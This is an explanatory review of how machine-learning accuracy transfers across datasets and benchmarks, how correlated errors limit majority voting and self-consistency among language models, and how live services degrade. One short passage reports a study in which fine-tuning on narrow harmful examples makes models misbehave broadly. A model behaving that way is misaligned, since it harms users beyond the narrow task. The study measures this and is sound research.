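| ImageNet (larger photos, many more classes) | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photos from automatic cameras | Photos from other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| | The same photos, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

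These fits use the *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. A straight line through raw percentages would eventually predict accuracies above 100%, but probits have no upper limit.

A later study, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, gives the line for neural networks on CIFAR-10.2:

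probit of new accuracy = 0.768 × probit of original accuracy − 0.287

A model with 95% accuracy on the original test has a probit of 1.645, so the line gives 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.98, or an accuracy of 84%. A model with 80% on the original test drops to 64%. This is a real version of test B, except that the weaker model loses more points. The models still lose this accuracy even though the line predicts the loss very well.

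### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the new data come from a hospital not in the training set. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. They also found no precise line for a version of the camera dataset that split the photos differently, or for CIFAR-10 photos with random noise in every pixel.

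They offer a partial explanation, based on a simplified task with two classes. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The new data multiply the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also nudge the centres in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

probit of new accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × probit of original accuracy

The nudge has little effect because a random direction in a space of thousands of features is almost unrelated to the directions a classifier uses. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 98% accuracy drops to about 92%, and one with 84% drops to about 76%.

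This calculation requires the clouds to keep their shape. Adding independent noise to every pixel changes the shape, because neighbouring pixels in a photo normally vary together. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photos, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence for the theory's account of this exception, but the theory doesn't explain why the line still holds under artificial fog.

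It does predict that pretraining on other data can move a model off the line, because the data may contain information about the change. Results are mixed. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, but models that classified CIFAR-10 photos without any training on them formed another line, with smaller drops in accuracy.

Miller and colleagues suggest using the line as a baseline for robustness. If a new training method improves accuracy on both the original and new data but the model stays on the line, ordinary progress could have produced the same gain. A model above the line does better on new data than others with the same original accuracy, an advantage researchers call *effective robustness*.

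A model above the line isn't necessarily better, though. Suppose the model with accuracies of 95% and 84% guesses at random on half of the photos. With ten classes, its accuracies fall to about 53% and 47%. The line predicts only 41% on the new data for a model at 53%, so the model now has six points of effective robustness.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

To use an accuracy line, someone has to label enough new data to draw it. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate it without labels. They measured how often two neural networks choose the same class, whether or not it is the right one. When accuracies lay close to a line, so did these agreement rates, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. The basic method has five steps:

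1. Take several neural networks trained for the same task and measure their accuracy on labelled in-distribution data.
2. For every pair of networks, calculate how often they agree on those data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line through the pairs.
4. Check how tightly the points follow the line. If they are widely scattered, don't rely on the estimates.
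5. Put each network's original accuracy into the equation of the line to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

On CIFAR-10.1, another rebuilt test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set, it gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. If z is the probit, a is the slope of the agreement line, and a bar marks the average over the two networks in a pair, then

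z̄(new accuracy) = z(new agreement) + a × [z̄(original accuracy) − z(original agreement)]

Everything on the right-hand side is known without labels for the new data. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy on the new data.

| New data | R² of agreement line | Average error, ALine-D | Lowest error among four other methods |
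|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 points | 4.4 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Animal photos | 0.424 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Tissue samples | 0.226 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |

The check in step 4 correctly flags the animal photos and the tissue samples, but passing it doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits very closely, but its slope differs from the accuracy line's, and the estimates are off by about 4 points.

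A company that has only one network can use copies saved at different stages of its training. With these copies, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The method requires neural networks, because for other classifiers, such as random forests, the agreement line had a different slope from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues don't know why.

### Features that help on one dataset and hurt on another

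If the line holds, the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is also the best choice for new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that choosing this way can select the wrong model because of *spurious features*, patterns that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

Suppose the background of an animal photo indicates the right class 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the new data, and the animal's shape indicates it 80% of the time in both.

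| Photos where the model relies on the background | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 45% |
| All | 90% | 10% |

Each step that improves the original score lowers the new one, so the points lie on a falling line.

Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their initial training seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the ten groups, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar ones rose. The trend was hard to see because accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied little, but it became obvious when the team retrained the last layers with a method that pushes 24 copies to rely on different features. In some groups, both accuracies rose at first, then accuracy on the new hospital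 fell.

Teney and colleagues also found falling trends, to some extent, in four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods. One was Waterbirds, where models classify birds shown against misleading backgrounds. They don't claim to know how common these trends are. The best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of their models on both kinds of data, so the trade-off applies to their way of training and isn't a fixed limit of the task.

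### Curves between large and small groups

A test set may also contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. Typically, 90% of the training photos came from a majority group and 10% from a minority, while the test set was split evenly. Plotting the models' accuracy on the minority against their accuracy on the majority produced a curve. Along part of it, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority, and elsewhere they did better on both.

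Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a minority group. If the minority makes up a tenth of the original test set, a model with 90% accuracy on the majority and 50% on the minority scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86% on that set, and 70% on a set with equal numbers from each group. A model with 95% and 40% scores 89.5% and 67.5%. The second model scores higher on the original set because the minority makes up so little of it.

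On the probit scale, the curve became a straight line for the three datasets without spurious features, as in Miller and colleagues' results, but stayed curved for the three with them. To test whether these features were the cause, Liang and colleagues varied only how strongly group and class were correlated, keeping the number of training images and the size of each class and group fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of separate datasets, which differ in many ways at once.

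Spurious features also make the agreement method overestimate models' accuracy, because models that rely on the same misleading background give the same wrong answers.

### Memorised mistakes can reverse the slope

Mislabeled training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which object type was linked to region. In one version of the data, they corrupted labels with probability 0.5.

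| Training | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, learned completely | Rising |
| Corrupted labels, learned completely | Falling |
| Corrupted labels, not learned completely | Rising, but weaker |

Memorising wrong labels can make a model less accurate on new data. One explanation is that the features that indicate the right answer can't account for a wrong label, so the model has to use irrelevant details of the image to memorise it. Relying on these details does little harm on similar data, but it can mislead the model when they differ in new data.

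In their simulations with corrupted labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise.

Corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is severe, and stopping training before the models had memorised everything was enough to keep the slope positive. The clean-label result shows that a spurious feature alone doesn't always reverse the relation. Whether it does probably depends on how misleading the feature is and how much the models differ in their reliance on it.

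### The choice of models can make or hide a line

Range restriction affects R² too. If the predictions from a line are typically off by 1.5 points, R² is 0.99 when the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.50 when their standard deviation is 1.5 points. Miller and colleagues' models range from very simple to highly accurate, which is the right choice for finding a general pattern. But an R² of 0.99 over that range doesn't show that we can use the line to choose between two leading models.

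A narrow selection of models can hide a relation. Teney and colleagues replotted their standard Camelyon17 models, keeping only those with ten passes of training and putting all ten groups on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical strip. A large earlier study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had shown the same pattern, with no trade-off. Discarding every model below the top in-distribution accuracy causes the same problem, because it excludes any model that is less accurate on familiar data but performs better on new data.

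Combining several families of models can even reverse a trend. In this invented example, each cell gives accuracy on familiar data and then on new data:

| Family | Short training | Medium training | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 60 | 72, 58 | 74, 56 |
| B | 80, 70 | 82, 68 | 84, 66 |
| C | 90, 80 | 92, 78 | 94, 76 |

The correlation is 0.92 across all nine models but −1 within each family, a reversal statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. A developer who uses accuracy on familiar data to choose a family will correctly pick C. If she then uses it to choose how long to train, she will pick the worst version of C for new data. Teney and colleagues cite a real case in which another team's face-photo classifiers showed falling trends within an overall rising one. To check for such a reversal, a tester can fit a separate line for each family, or subtract each family's average from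 its models' scores before fitting one line.

### The choice of datasets

The result also depends on which datasets the researcher compares. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods on benchmarks that are all supposed to measure resistance to spurious features. Each method's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. The scores varied about equally on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the benchmarks didn't disagree because one was too easy to show differences between the methods.

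Bell and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks don't measure the same thing. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then calculated how much better the second model predicted the labels of the worst group. A large advantage means that the spurious feature makes the task much harder. The advantage was large for Waterbirds, but on NICO++ the reweighted model did worse than the normal one. Bell and colleagues recommend that developers calculate the same figure for their own data and rely on the benchmark with the closest value, instead of averaging benchmarks that disagree.

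### Correlations between language-model benchmarks

In the image studies, the two datasets usually have the same task and labels. Language-model benchmarks often test different tasks, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, but models that score higher on one still tend to score higher on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared eight benchmarks and found correlations between 0.42 and 0.96, with an average of 0.82. The lowest correlation was between WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

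An average correlation of 0.82 is strong, but predictions based on it are much less precise than those from the image lines. It corresponds to an R² of 0.67, so if scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction is typically off by about 9 points (15 × √(1 − 0.67)).

The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, and concludes that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. The data may not support that conclusion, because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.04 runs from −0.87 to 0.89.

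Researchers have also asked whether a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity, can account for these correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance overall. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which means that the factor explained at least about 58% of each benchmark's variance (the square of the loading). The paper interprets the result as a weakness of current testing, since many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

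Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study by Ilić and Gignac that found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. They could best describe the results with a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. A model's number of parameters explained about 25% of the variation in the general factor. In a smaller study of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

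The number of factors depends partly on which models are sampled. A set that runs from tiny to very large models will produce a strong general factor, just as a wide range of image classifiers produces a tight line. The factor describes which scores rise together but doesn't explain why.

Benchmarks that correlate positively overall can correlate negatively once the general factor is removed. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted its leaderboard data well. But among models with the same general score, those that did better on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. The paper suggests that vague common sense can conflict with factual accuracy. The overall positive correlation could therefore mislead a developer choosing between two equally capable models.

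Fine-tuned language models allow a closer comparison with the image studies, because researchers know which data they fine-tuned the models on. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes models on one dataset and tests them on several others. It removes the part of each result that in-distribution accuracy predicts, then correlates what remains across pairs of new datasets. This tests whether a model that scores higher than predicted on one new dataset also does so on another, which a plain correlation can't show.

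### Whether language models keep their rank

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on narrow, harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely, and ranked models by this measure on each of 13 fine-tuning datasets. The order was broadly stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.80 between pairs of rankings, but the correlation between the rankings for one mathematics dataset and one medical dataset was only 0.33.

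The paper also removed one dataset at a time, and the resulting overall ranking always correlated at 0.905 or higher with the original. This is much weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the averages being compared have 12 of the 13 datasets in common. Even if scores on different datasets were unrelated but equally spread, the expected correlation between the averages would be about √(12/13), or 0.96. The correlations between separate datasets are more informative.

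Changing the mix of questions can also reorder models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used four methods to choose test sets of 1,000 questions from a large collection, and ran 100 simulations. Two of the methods followed the mix of topics in existing evaluations, including Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard could keep its overall shape when the mix changed, while individual models moved and some pairs swapped places. A company choosing between two closely ranked models should therefore compare them on a mix of questions that resembles its own use, even if the leaderboard looks stable.

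## Whether agreement is a sign of correct answers

A company that tests models on the kind of questions it needs answered often has no answer key. It may instead ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and trust the most common answer. How reliable that answer is depends on how often wrong answers also repeat.

### Three judges and a majority vote

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the calculation is short:

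1. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the questions.
2. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%.
3. The majority is right on the sum of these, 89.6%.

Unanimous verdicts are even more accurate. All three judges are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the questions and wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%, so when they agree they are right 51.2 / (51.2 + 0.8), or 98.5%, of the time.

If all three judges are wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone. In an intermediate case, all three judges get the same tenth of the questions wrong, and on the rest each judge is independently right 89% of the time, which keeps individual accuracy at 80%.

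| Judges' errors | Majority of three is right | Unanimous verdict is right | Majority of a huge panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| A tenth of the questions mislead everyone | 86.9% | 86.2% | 90% |
| Identical | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle case, a two-to-one verdict is right 89% of the time, slightly more often than a unanimous one, because verdicts on the misleading questions are always unanimous.

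*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. Other shared errors only slow the improvement. With a correlation of γ between n voters, the share of votes for an answer varies as much as it would with n / [1 + (n − 1)γ] independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, the share varies as much with 1,000 voters as it would with about ten independent ones.

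### Models that are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models share errors. They used answers from two leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and on one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs.

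Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so using models from several companies does not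 reliably make them independent.

The random baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are. A good exam question has a plausible wrong option, and two unrelated models can both choose it. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are also counted as sharing a mistake. Accurate models make few other errors, so such questions could account for a larger share of their errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right.

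Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges others by using its own answers as the key. A weaker model gets credit for every mistake it shares with the judge, and a stronger one loses points where it is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, and scores were especially inflated for weaker models from the judge's own company.

A simulation using the résumé ratings shows the effect of treating correlated models as independent. In it, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The 20 rejections each of these applicants received were clearly not independent, though some of the applicants may have been poor candidates for any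 firm.

### Finding models that fail separately

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used models' answers to unrelated questions to try to predict which models share errors. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared the responses with a compression program. If two texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have patterns in common. To isolate the similarity due to the order of the characters, the researchers subtracted the similarity that remained after they scrambled the texts.

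One study measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. To account for wrong options that many models choose, it compared each pair with how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on the same question. Pairs whose texts differed more in their patterns shared fewer errors. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between pattern differences and shared errors was −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning alone didn't predict shared errors.

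A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so it isn't enough to identify a safe pair of models. Tieman and Markou also didn't test whether a panel of dissimilar models votes better. Until someone does, a developer who has labelled questions can check more directly by counting the errors the models share on them.

### Forecasts with the same outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much larger correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models. The average was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For people, Spiro cites earlier research that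 found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

The calculation itself produces much of that correlation, because both models' errors are differences from the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and two models make random forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.80, even though the forecasts are independent.

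The models may still produce forecasts in similar ways, but the correlation of 0.77 isn't enough to show that. Calculating the correlation separately for questions whose answer turned out to be yes and those whose answer turned out to be no would remove the effect of the outcome. Comparing the models with people would also require the same calculation using individual people's forecasts on the same questions, which Spiro didn't have.

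### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

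The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. Their combined vote was almost ten points more accurate than that and beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the best four partly because the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, had equal votes. Someone who knows which model is best would do better to use it, but otherwise the vote is probably a better choice than a model picked at random.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers but that voting can't extract them. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% is not evidence that the group knows the answers.

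Some of the shared failures come from the questions. All 15 models missed five questions. One depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none".

Voting works better when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that all members of a panel agree on the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*, because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. It also finds that a panel of different models can be right more often than repeated samples from one model of similar accuracy, but the repeated samples can give a better indication of which answers to trust.

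### Voting over one model's answers

*Self-consistency* is a common way to improve one model's answers. The developer samples several answers to a question at a temperature above zero and keeps the most common one. This works if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one, even if the model is usually wrong.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples. If the other 60% are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer will be the most common one once there are enough samples. If they all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote over five samples is right only 32% of the time, and taking more samples lowers that rate.

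Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning at length changes how a model's errors are spread. The study used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so it could compare the two modes within the same model. Each model answered the problems in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. For each problem, Althoubi calculated pairwise agreement among the wrong answers only, meaning the chance that two of them match.

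Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. On MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The two modes fail on different problems, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

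Voting is less effective when samples make the same error, but reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, whether or not the models reasoned. Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

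High agreement can also be a poor sign of correctness on hard questions. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The percentage is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs, without a record of the exact model version. Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

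### Measuring the spread of meanings

For free-text answers, *semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, whatever their wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other.
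3. Calculate −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

If four of five answers mean Canberra and one means Sydney, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. It is 0 if all five mean the same city, whether that city is Canberra or Sydney.

Researchers usually score such a warning signal by its *AUROC*, the chance that a random wrong answer looks more uncertain than a random right one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, so it detects guesses well. It scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where all 16 answers agreed. The definition almost guarantees this, because an error that never varies can't look more uncertain than a right answer.

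*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The models had probably learned many of these misconceptions from their training text, so they repeated them consistently.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95%. As a sign of correctness, agreement among ten samples scored 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. Scores near 0.5 are unsurprising because such confident answers leave little disagreement to measure, but these are the answers users are most likely to trust. A measure of how widely the model's final layer spread its probability over possible words scored higher, at 0.69 and 0.73, though it requires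 access to the model's internals.

A second model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a mid-sized Qwen model made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% on Helm, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% has no such restriction, and the second model had to repeat the error in every sample.

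Tan and colleagues also trained a small detector on the first model's internal states and another on those of a second model that had read the answer. On self-consistent errors, combining the two raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, even when the training questions came from a different dataset. However, training the detectors requires labelled examples, which many people who rely on agreement don't have.

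### What disagreement proves

If a question has only one right answer, two answers with different meanings can't both be right, so inconsistency proves at least one error even without an answer key. If the most common of n answers appears m times, at least n − m answers are wrong. For example, if a model is asked for Australia's capital five times and answers Canberra three times, Sydney once and Melbourne once, this minimum is two, and two answers are wrong. If it answers Sydney three times, Canberra once and Melbourne once, the minimum is still two, but four answers are wrong. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

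The rule also limits average accuracy. If the most common answer to each question makes up 70% of the runs on average across a set of questions, the model's average accuracy on those runs can't be above 70%. The rule holds only if the scorer treats equivalent answers as the same and any rewording keeps the question's meaning.

Consistency gives no such proof in the other direction. A model that always gives the same answer could be right on every question or on none, as could a model whose answer stays the same across paraphrases. Agreement is only evidence of correctness if right answers repeat more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model's first answer is right on a share a of the questions, and later runs all repeat it with probability r if it is right and w if it is wrong. Then

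chance of being right when all runs agree = ar / [ar + (1 − a)w]

With an accuracy of 70% and r = 0.9, the result depends heavily on w:

| Chance that a wrong answer repeats | Chance that a repeated answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 70% |

In the last row, agreement adds nothing to what the tester already knew. She can estimate r and w from questions with known answers, but the estimates apply only to similar questions. If the model's errors on the questions used for the estimates are mostly guesses, agreement will look far more trustworthy than it is on questions about common misconceptions.

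## Observations of systems in use

Records of real use contain the requests that people actually make, and they cover the months in which companies update a model and the software around it. But researchers can't control which requests people make, so measured accuracy can change even when the model doesn't. For example, if a model answers 90% of easy requests correctly and 50% of hard ones, its accuracy falls from 82% to 74% when hard requests grow from 20% to 40% of the total.

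One partial remedy is to send the same questions to a live service at intervals. Any difference in the results must then come from the service or from run-to-run noise. But the results also depend on which questions the tester chose.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The result appeared to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had gotten worse.

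In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task, and that only their usual answer had changed.

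The current version of the paper, from October 2023, adds 500 composites. The first four rows below come from its results, and the last two show simple rules for comparison. The last-digit rule classifies a number as composite if it ends in 5 or an even digit, and as prime otherwise.

| Version or rule | Right on primes | Right on composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
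| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Last digit only | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

The March version of GPT-4 did much better on this set than Narayanan and Kapoor found, probably because they left out composites with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would match GPT-4's 84%, so the score is weak evidence that the model could test for primes.

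Still, GPT-4's behavior changed between March and June. When the prompt told it to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. Accuracy fell 33 points with that instruction but only 9 points without it, from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from the June version no longer following the instruction to reason first.

If every question in a test set has the same right answer, a high score could reflect either ability or a habit of giving that answer. In a set balanced between two answers, always giving the same one scores only 50%, but the tester should also report accuracy separately for each right answer and check how well a crude shortcut would score.

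Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to the programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The newer version often added text around its code, and the test counted this as a failure even if the code was correct. But they agreed that such changes matter to developers, because a product that runs the output directly will break. On questions that require combining several facts, however, GPT-4's share of exactly matching answers rose from 1% to 38%.

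### Faults that evaluations missed

The service can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Effect on answers | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Lower quality | 5 August to 4 September, when the company began to roll out a fix that reached the last platform on 18 September |
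| A wrong server setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| A bug in a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic over its servers, the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one request go to the wrong servers. If requests were independent, someone who sent 50 at the 0.8% rate would have a 33% chance of having at least one affected. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some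 users got many bad answers while others got none, and their reports seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic says that its evaluations were too noisy, and that they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault was hard to detect at the start. If 0.8% of requests are affected, average accuracy can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on a before-and-after difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of questions in each run. Reducing that margin to 0.8 points takes about 19,000 questions per run. The evaluation also has to run on the servers that customers use.

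The compiler bug was hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters. This check is far more sensitive to the second fault than average accuracy, because Thai letters almost never belong in an answer to an English question.

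A similar episode followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April to three changes in its products:

1. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
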